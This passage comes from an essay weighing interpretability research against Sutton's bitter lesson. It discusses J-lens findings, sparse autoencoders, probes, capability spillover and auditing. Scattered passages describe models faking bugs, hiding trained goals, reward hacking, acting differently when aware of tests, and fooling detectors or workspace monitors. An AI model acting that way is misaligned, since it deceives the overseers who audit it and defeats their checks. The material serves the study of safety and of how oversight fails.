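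Because the vector for "spider" might already contain some "8", Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping the intermediate step with swapping the answer. Swapping the intermediate step took effect earlier in the network. They also built representations of intermediate steps by a different method and split each into a part made of J-lens vectors and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for only about 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer on 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer on 28% of trials, and on only 6% when the researchers held the J-lens part fixed.

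They call this set of representations the J-space and compare it to the global workspace, a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems. The comparison is disputed, but the structure matters here either way. Typically about 25 J-lens vectors are active at a time. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, far more components of the network read from and write to these patterns than to ordinary patterns, in some places about a hundred times as many.

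This way of thinking about a network is simple and appears to be true, but it simplifies only how the network arranges its contents. The contents are as varied as the vocabulary, which has an entry for every word or piece of a word that the model might output. Sutton could accept the finding and still call the contents irredeemably complex.

### How much of a model's behaviour this explains

Gurnee and colleagues report several numbers that might seem to answer this, but they measure different things.

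| What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of the variation in activations that lies in the J-space | Never more than 10% |
| Two-step questions on which the answer followed a swapped intermediate | 54% in Claude Haiku 4.5, 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 |
| Swaps that worked across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers | 76 of 192, or 101 of 192 at double strength |
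| Multi-step reasoning after removing the most active J-lens vectors from many layers | Accuracy near zero |
| Multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification after the same removal | Almost unaffected |

The J-space holds less than a tenth of the variation, but multi-step reasoning depends on it almost entirely, so its share of the variation does not show how much behaviour depends on it. When the researchers removed it while the model read ordinary text, most predictions of the next token changed much less than in multi-step reasoning. This explanation therefore leaves out most of what a language model does, measured token by token.

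To continue a passage with lines of fixed width, a model has to track how many characters each line contains. In one experiment, when a model continued such a passage, no numbers appeared in the J-space, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties didn't change where it broke the line. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, the model answered "46", and the same swap changed the answer to "65". The model had the count in both cases, but the lens could find it only when the task required the model to report or reason about it.

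Even where the J-space matters, it gives only a partial explanation. The lens shows that the model represents "spider" before answering "8", but not how it gets from one to the other. Nanda, one of the experts whom Anthropic invited to respond in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), describes this as finding the variables without the algorithm. Gurnee and colleagues add that the lens can identify only concepts with a single-token name, doesn't show how concepts relate to one another, and sometimes produces lists of words that they can't interpret.

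Nanda accepts that the workspace exists, although he is less sure about its finer properties. His team tried to repeat the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller open model. Some results held up, including those on translation between languages, but those on poetry and arithmetic did not, perhaps because the team made mistakes or the model was weaker. On two-step questions, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate step, so the experiment couldn't show that Qwen was reasoning in two steps. The structure is well supported in Anthropic's models but only partly confirmed elsewhere.

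Gurnee and colleagues also used their account to make a new prediction. If a model reasons with representations of what it might say, then changing what it would say if interrupted should change how it behaves when it isn't interrupted. They stopped Haiku 4.5 mid-task, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on reflections that drew on ethical principles. On a test in which an agent had faked a software bug and the model had to report on the work, its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, even though it never reflected aloud during the test. When they removed the vectors for ethical words that training had strengthened, the score rose back to 0.22. Nanda liked the experiment but thought other theories of language models could have suggested it too. The experiment still shows that a partial explanation can lead to a successful intervention.

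### Analysis by hand and by learned tools

The lesson can also apply to how interpretability research is done. The work on curve detectors and the months spent on Chinchilla resemble the work of chess programmers who wrote rules for pawn structure. In each case, skilled people study one part of one system, and what they learn doesn't help much with the next system. Under Sutton's idea of "meta-methods", researchers would build general tools that find structure by search and learning.

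A sparse autoencoder is such a tool. It has no list of concepts to look for. For each list of activations x, it computes strengths c₁, c₂ and so on, none of them negative, and training adjusts the strengths and the patterns d to reduce

loss = |x − (c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + …)|² + λ(c₁ + c₂ + …)

The first term is the squared error in rebuilding the activations. The second penalizes the total strength, which pushes most strengths to zero, and λ sets how heavy the penalty is. Engineers keep every pattern at length 1 because the autoencoder could otherwise avoid the penalty by making the patterns longer and the strengths smaller.

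Minimising this objective can produce features other than the ones the network uses. Suppose a network represents French text by the pattern (1, 0) and a particular bridge by (0, 1), and a French text about the bridge produces the activations (3, 4). Using both patterns takes strengths of 3 and 4, so with λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.7. A single pattern (0.6, 0.8), meaning "the bridge, in French", rebuilds the same activations with a strength of 5 and a penalty of 0.5. If such texts are common enough, training will favour the combined feature, even though the network handles language and bridges separately. More computation won't correct this, because the combined feature has the lower loss.

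Nanda's team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. At first it tried to improve the autoencoders' scores for rebuilding activations in an interpretable form. He says he didn't learn much from this, because a better score didn't show that the tool was useful. When the team tested them on practical tasks, the autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of. But when the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, simpler methods did better.

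One of these tasks was to detect harmful requests that users had disguised to get past a model's refusals. A linear probe did this very well, even on kinds of disguise it hadn't been trained on, because the model's activations still indicated harm when the model complied. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite the fact that a simple baseline beat autoencoders on such a task as evidence against the field. It is evidence against autoencoders, but the baseline also uses the model's internals.

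The probe and the autoencoder both learn from data, so the probe's win also doesn't show that human knowledge beats learning. The probe trains directly on the distinction researchers care about, while the autoencoder trains on a substitute. But the probe doesn't help when nobody knows what to look for. In a contest that Nanda described to 80,000 Hours, teams tried to find a goal that Anthropic researchers had secretly trained into a model. One team with access to a sparse autoencoder won so quickly that its member in New York finished before his colleagues on the West Coast had started work.

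### Models that explain other models

Someone still has to say what each of the 34 million features means. Newer methods train a language model to describe activations in ordinary language. One kind of model answers questions about an activation. Another, the natural-language autoencoder, turns an activation into text and then tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards informative descriptions because the rebuilt activation is wrong if the text loses too much.

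These methods can express relations and longer phrases that the J-lens can't. Gurnee and colleagues note that they take much more compute and can confabulate, producing fluent descriptions that don't match what is in the activations. The training objective partly explains this risk. A description can help rebuild an activation as long as both halves of the autoencoder use its words in the same way, even if that isn't their ordinary meaning. So the tool may become harder to trust as it becomes more powerful, and people need an independent way to check it.

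AI agents can then run the tools. Anthropic gave the J-lens to an auditing agent, a program that investigates another model's behaviour. In Nanda's assessment, the lens did somewhat better than sparse autoencoders and about as well as natural-language autoencoders in some settings, but much worse at detecting reward hacking and unexpected changes of language. He also isn't sure that the test's reference answers were correct, because he isn't confident enough in natural-language autoencoders. Agreement between two unreliable tools gives some reassurance, but comparing them can't reveal a mistake they share.

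He doesn't expect the J-lens to flag everything important, and he expects many false alarms. He thinks basically no existing interpretability technique does better. Gurnee and colleagues add that if a model has practised a harmful behaviour until it is automatic, the behaviour may skip the workspace, just as counting characters does, and a monitor that watches only the workspace would miss it.

### Whether more computation would bring more understanding

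The J-lens is a difficult case for the view that scale will solve interpretability. An older method, the tuned lens, learns its map from the middle layers to the output by training it to match the model's final predictions. The J-lens calculates its map from the network's own rates of change. Gurnee and colleagues found that, on questions with an unspoken intermediate step, the tuned lens tended to show the answer instead of that step. Its training rewards this because a map that has learned that "spider" usually leads to "eight" can improve its predictions by showing "eight".

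Extra computation also did little for the J-lens. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 prompts but found that ten worked almost as well. Nanda's team built a rough version for a model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour, using four prompts and eight chips. The improvement over earlier lenses came from a person's idea about what to measure. But that idea contains no facts about spiders or any other subject and works on any network of this type, so it is the sort of human contribution that is compatible with the bitter lesson.

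In each of Sutton's examples, researchers had a clear measure of success, such as whether a chess program won or a speech system got the words right. Search and learning could use growing computation because they had something definite to improve. Understanding has no such measure. When researchers substitute one that is easy to compute, such as reconstruction error or agreement with the final output, the lesson predicts that scale will improve that measure, but not that the researchers will understand more.

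Researchers could use better scores, such as how well a tool helps people or agents predict a model's behaviour on new prompts or find goals that someone has hidden in it. They could then have computers search for tools that score well and test the best ones on models the search hadn't used. If that worked, the bitter lesson would give some reason to expect learned tools to overtake analysis by hand. But the tests would have to resemble the real problem. Nanda warns that training a trait into a model may disturb its internals and leave the trait unusually easy to see, so a tool could be good at finding planted goals and still miss one that arose naturally.

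People would remain a bottleneck even then. DeepMind researchers identified chess concepts that AlphaZero had discovered and used specially chosen positions to teach them to grandmasters, including former world champions. Afterwards the grandmasters said they had learned something new. Nanda knows of no other case in which people have extracted superhuman knowledge from a network this way, and he says it took a great deal of work. An agent that examined a million features overnight could report that a model cheats, and its users could check by watching the model. Understanding why it cheats would be harder. Olah understood curve detectors well enough to build his own, and for users to understand the cheating that well, somebody would still have to explain it to them, and they would have to follow the explanation.

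## What the bitter lesson can still say about capability spillover

The usual form of the bitter-lesson reply fails because the meaning of "knowledge" changes partway through. A defender can repair it by talking only about parts that people design and fix in place:

1. In the long run, fixed parts that people design from their own insight usually lose to simpler designs that use more computation.
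2. A designer who copies a finding about learned internals into an architecture adds a part of this kind.
3. So most of the gains from copied designs will not last.

Each term now has the same meaning throughout, and Sutton's histories count as evidence for step 1. But the conclusion covers only designers who copy what they find, as H3's designers partly did. It leaves out engineers who add gates to stabilize the training of any transformer, and researchers who use probes as rewards. To conclude that interpretability will cause little capability spillover, a defender must also claim that nearly all spillover comes from copied designs, and Sutton's essay contains no evidence about that.

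### What is left after a partial discount

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on that extra premise. Suppose that, if the bitter lesson were false, interpretability would bring very powerful AI forward by twelve months, six from copied designs and six from everything else. If the lesson removes 90% of the gain from copied designs, that part falls to 0.6 months. The other six months are unaffected, so interpretability would still bring very powerful AI forward by 6.6 months, or 55% of the original twelve.

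In general, if s is the share of spillover that comes from copied designs and d is the fraction of it that the lesson removes, then

remaining share = 1 − s × d

| Share from copied designs (s) | Remaining spillover when d = 90% |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 90% | 19% |
| 50% | 55% |
| 20% | 82% |

In the example, half the spillover would remain even if the bitter lesson removed every gain from copied designs. The reply is reassuring only if s, the share of spillover that comes from copied designs, is close to 100%. Nobody has measured s, but the published cases don't suggest it is that high, because the gates in Qwen's models weren't copied from a circuit and have been used in much larger models than H3 has.

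The 90% discount may also be too high. In the earlier toy example, a copied part cut the reducible loss to 0.9 and added a floor of 0.02. If computation doubles every two years, the part initially gives a lead of about 2.4 years over a rival without it. The lead is still 2.1 years after ten years and 1.8 years after twenty. It takes about 44 years to shrink by 90%, or about 18 years if the floor is 0.05. So the discount depends on when very powerful AI arrives, and someone who expects it within a decade should apply a much smaller one.

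The discount applies to particular uses of a finding, so researchers also can't apply it to the finding itself before they publish. The induction circuit inspired H3, and Wang and Murfet later used it to test whether they could control when a mechanism forms in training. The repaired reply covers only H3. When Olsson and colleagues described induction heads in 2022, they could hardly have known which uses would follow.

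### The record so far

The case against worrying about spillover can rest on the historical record instead of Sutton's essay. In a 2023 post on whether to publish mechanistic interpretability research, Lawrence Chan and Marius Hobbhahn, another safety researcher, said that most capability advances had come from high-level insights combined with trial and error, without any detailed understanding of networks. As far as they could tell, interpreting particular networks had led to very few gains that wouldn't have happened anyway. They allowed two exceptions.

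In another discussion, someone wrote that good interpretability tools resemble the debugging tools that are known to speed up capability work. A sceptical commenter asked for one substantial advance in the state of the art that interpretability research had decisively influenced, and added that being able to imagine one wasn't evidence. The reply was Hyena, a weak example because it had not been tested at scale. In a later thread, another sceptic said that a paper introducing a technique shouldn't be the main evidence that the technique is good.

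GatedNorm is a better answer now, because an explanation of trained networks led to it and a large model uses it. Whether it is "substantial" and "decisive" is debatable, since steadier training and slightly higher benchmark scores are useful but modest gains, but there is now at least one case.

The commenter who issued the challenge also proposed separating safety from capabilities by recording general capability scores and safety scores for every intervention and seeing which ones change. That is a sensible test of a finished technique, and Goodfire's hallucination experiment would pass it, since Gemma's benchmark scores barely changed. But it is a poor test of an insight, because an insight can take effect through later work. The paper on induction heads improved no model when it appeared, and any effect it had came through what other people did afterward. The hallucination probes may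 matter most for showing how to grade answers cheaply, which Gemma's scores don't measure either.

Some influence is too diffuse to list. In the later thread, one participant compared Chris Olah's articles to a well-liked linear algebra textbook. Nobody can name an AI advance that came from the textbook, yet it has probably made many researchers a little better at their jobs. The sceptic replied that the intuitions that matter most for capabilities seemed to come from elsewhere. Neither could settle the question, and it is hard to think of a study that would.

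Hobbhahn and Chan saw a more serious weakness in their own argument. The lack of capability gains may only mean that interpretability is too far behind the most advanced models to be useful for anything yet, in which case the record is little evidence about what stronger tools would do. They also thought that a few publishing decisions would carry most of the impact, so five harmless minor papers are not evidence that a major one would be harmless.

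Suppose, again with an invented number, that one finding in twenty leads to a large capability gain. The chance that ten findings in a row lead to none is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. We should therefore expect ten findings with no large gain, even if further findings are quite likely to produce one eventually.

The bitter lesson came up in that later thread too, when the sceptic remarked that mechanistic understanding had historically underperformed as a research strategy and cited the lesson when asked for the basis. Used this way, the lesson summarises a track record, and it's easy to count the same failures twice, as the record and as the lesson that explains it. Sutton's four histories are separate evidence, but they concern people who understood chess or speech, not trained networks. The sceptic also expected interpretability to start helping capabilities as it improved, and was unsure only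 whether it would help more than working on capabilities directly.

### Competing with trial and error

A better version of the bitter-lesson reply starts from what AI companies do instead of interpretability. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019) describes how Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, thought interpretability could make AI safer. In the comments, Olah explained why he wasn't very worried about speeding up capabilities. He argued that ordinary machine learning and neural architecture search, in which software trains many candidate designs and keeps the best, are such strong competitors that understanding would have to improve a great deal before designing models from principles could rival them. He therefore expected significant benefits from interpretability before it sped up capabilities.

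Olah gave an example from InceptionV1, the image classifier in which his group found the curve detectors. Neurons that detect three-dimensional curvature form a cluster in one place in the network, which suggests that adding neurons there might help it recognize curved surfaces better. His team spent a lot of time reaching this tentative conclusion. Meanwhile, someone else added many new layers almost at random, tried a dozen other changes, and got much better results.

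This happened even though inspection yields much more information per experiment. Olah estimated that a typical experiment yields one or two bits of information, because it shows little more than whether the loss went up or down. Ten yes-or-no results can distinguish at most about a thousand explanations (2¹⁰). Someone who can see which part of the network is at fault might skip most of those experiments. But a company with enough computers can run them all, as Qwen's researchers did when they trained more than 30 variants of gated attention.

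The argument has an advantage over the bitter-lesson reply because it applies whether the knowledge concerns chess or circuits, and whether or not anyone builds it in. Any use of understanding, including a repair to the training method, has to beat what a company could get by spending the same money on experiments. The argument is also partly in the spirit of Sutton's essay, since architecture search is a general method that improves with computation.

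The bitter lesson's argument is weak where it assumes that understanding competes with search. The design of H3 used small tests taken from work on induction heads, and these tests reduced the computation needed to search for an architecture. If an insight lets a company discard twenty of thirty candidates without training them, the company can use the saved computation on other candidates. The gain may be modest, but it adds to what search provides and grows with the amount of searching.

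Olah's 2019 reassurance was also conditional. He said he would be more cautious if further interpretability work seemed to be accelerating capabilities. The best candidate he could then name for a capability success was a study of the checkerboard patterns that some networks leave in the images they generate, and he thought it had mainly helped get models to do what people intended. GatedNorm would be a stronger candidate than that study.

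In the same discussion, the researcher Steven Byrnes distinguished two kinds of understanding. He thought that understanding the weights and activations of one trained model was great for safety, while understanding why an architecture or learning algorithm works well did a lot for capabilities and little for safety. If the two stayed separate, spillover would be easy to avoid. Olah answered that many people expect the first kind to lead to the second. He had asked respected researchers at leading groups what would make them care about interpretability, and almost all wanted steps they could take to improve their models. He concluded that the field would grow much faster once it could offer such steps, which would also help capabilities.

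Nate Soares expects the opposite order from Olah. He worries that if interpretability succeeds enough to matter, it will stumble on serious capability improvements before it produces big alignment gains. But his guess at the time of writing was that the field wasn't close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. He thinks growing the field is important and that secrecy would hinder that.

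Much of this disagreement arises because Olah and Soares count different things as a return on safety. According to evhub, Olah put the greatest weight on auditing, which means examining a model before release and discarding it if it has learned the wrong thing. Soares has in mind directing a system much more capable than people toward the outcomes we want. Catching a fault in today's models may well come before large capability gains, while directing a superhuman system comes after them, so both could be right. Neither prediction depends on whether the knowledge involved is built in.

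### Do safety gains and capability gains rise together?

Hobbhahn and Chan thought that the capability value of interpretability is probably proportional to its usefulness for alignment, because better tools yield better insights for both. Lucius Bushnaq holds the same view more firmly. He doesn't think the theory of neural networks has separate branches for building powerful AI and for aiming it, just as quantum mechanics doesn't have separate branches for bombs and reactors. He says some insights may help one side a bit more, but he doubts that anyone could tell which ones in advance, and he expects that this will often become clear only years after publication.

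Bushnaq expects large capability gains from deep understanding because he thinks people found the present architectures mostly by poorly informed guesswork, and he sees little sign that these are near the limit of what existing hardware and data allow. Someone who could write a program as good as GPT-2 by hand would know a lot about where current architectures are wasteful. Even if trial and error works well today, it may miss large improvements that understanding would make possible.

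If safety benefits and capability gains really are proportional, the bitter-lesson reply defeats itself. Suppose an interpretability tool of quality q gives safety benefits of 3q and capability gains of 2q. The capability gains are negligible only if q is close to zero, and then the safety benefits are negligible too. Bushnaq accepts this for current tools, which he considers quite safe and not much help with alignment. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* drew a similar comment about weak tools, but proportionality makes it a general rule.

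Critics and supporters of interpretability have both said it could advance capabilities. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* includes possible harm among its objections to the research, because successful use for safety could also be useful for capabilities. Neel Nanda, who wants the field to be large and thriving, also expected work that helps safety to help capabilities too when he gave his opinion for Hobbhahn and Chan's post. He thought interpretability was far better on balance than most capability work, and he singled out interpretability-assisted training from human feedback as likely to boost both safety and capabilities.

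But the rule has exceptions. Stephen Casper, who also contributed to the post, pointed out that many methods for making networks more interpretable make them perform worse, such as techniques that force a network to keep its concepts separate, split it into modules or pass its information through a bottleneck. Proportionality seems a reasonable expectation for deep understanding of the kind Bushnaq describes, but a poor guide to individual techniques.

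Even strict proportionality wouldn't show that the research is a mistake, since 3q is more than 2q. Some people would accept the spillover openly. One participant in the discussion preferred a world where capabilities arrive six months sooner but everyone who trains a model can look inside it, and does, to one where they arrive later but the tools don't exist. They argued that tools get good because thousands of people use them, complain about them and fix them, so keeping them secret does more harm than keeping a single insight secret. Someone else objected that people can build an AI they don't understand out of parts they do.

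Hobbhahn and Chan recommended that researchers first show work that could greatly advance capabilities to a few trusted people, and publish the rest widely. Soares would like a network of organisations that share findings freely and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. Either policy requires people to judge a finding's potential in advance, which Bushnaq thinks they usually can't do. According to Sharkey and colleagues, the field's open questions still include how to reduce the risks of interpretability research and how to communicate results in a way that minimizes the chance of misuse.

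### Applying the same discount to safety

Using the bitter lesson to dismiss interpretability's effect on capabilities also casts doubt on its safety benefits. If computation overtakes findings about networks' internals, the safety uses of those findings will probably fade along with the dangerous ones.

The discount does seem to apply equally to safety measures that people build into a network. A network with a bottleneck that makes it easier to read but worse at its job has to compete with ordinary networks that keep improving. Companies will be tempted to drop the bottleneck, which may reduce performance more as they get more computation. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports some progress on inherently interpretable models, but no sign that the techniques will become efficient enough for the most advanced ones.

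Audits are different because an auditor doesn't have to improve the model. The bitter lesson compares systems that do the same task, and an audit does a different task from the model it examines. The auditor also doesn't need a full explanation. Anyone who saw the enormous activations that led to GatedNorm could tell that something odd was happening, but finding a working repair required an explanation of what the large values were for.

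The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows that a method can be useful even when researchers have a very incomplete picture of what is happening inside the model. Google DeepMind reports that subtracting the vector for test awareness raised the model's measured rate of misaligned behaviour from 0% to roughly 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders, which the field had worked on for years, didn't beat it. Nanda, who calls probes simple and boring, told 80,000 Hours that he has become "a big convert" to them because they work.

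evhub describes auditing as a "mulligan", the golfer's term for a second try at a bad shot. Some invented numbers show what that is worth. Suppose that one training run in five produces a model with a dangerous fault, and that an auditor's tool catches 80% of the faulty models and never flags a sound one. Developers throw away the flagged models and train again. On each run, 16% of models are thrown away, 80% are sound and 4% are faulty but pass. The chance that a released model is faulty is therefore 0.04 / 0.84, or about 4.8%, down from 20%. The developers need about 1.2 training runs on average, and nobody has to know what caused the fault. Nothing in this process makes the released model more capable.

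However, the benefit disappears if the faulty models are the ones that fool the tool. evhub limits the idea to models that aren't actively trying to deceive the people inspecting them. In the example, if all the dangerously faulty models are deceptive and the tool catches none of them, the chance of releasing a faulty model goes back to 20%. Developers who retrain repeatedly also end up with whatever faults the tool misses. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", and would score very well on a benchmark while missing strategic deception.

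So detecting a fault takes less understanding than repairing it, but detecting every fault that matters may take more. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the field to assess whether understanding models makes them safer. They write that it isn't clear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable and sufficient for the serious failures that behavioural methods handle badly. They also examine the risk of false confidence from partial or mistaken understanding.

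Capability researchers, by contrast, can make good use of a partial understanding because they can check it against a loss. An engineer with five shaky explanations of why training is unstable can try five fixes and keep the one that works. A safety researcher trying to explain why a model behaved well may have no experiment that shows which explanation is right, particularly if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. This difference is a better reason than anything in Sutton's essay to expect safety to gain less than capabilities from the same partial insight, and it supports Soares.

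Potts's comparison of the two records ought to trouble people who rely on the reply. In August 2025 he listed improvements to models that he credited to interpretability, including H3 and registers, but he had no success story for safety. The safety gains he knew of seemed to come mostly from testing behaviour, adjusting training and designing software well. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would rely on massive adversarial testing in the near term and invest seriously in interpretability over the long term, for when the tests began to fail. The Sonnet 4.5 audit is the sort of safety success he lacked, though it is only one case. His broad definition of interpretability also lengthens his list of capability gains.

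Detection can also spill over into capabilities, as it did when the hallucination probes supplied a training reward. A company can train on a good detector even if others want to use it only for audits. That training may also teach the model to fool the detector, and auditors could then no longer rely on it.
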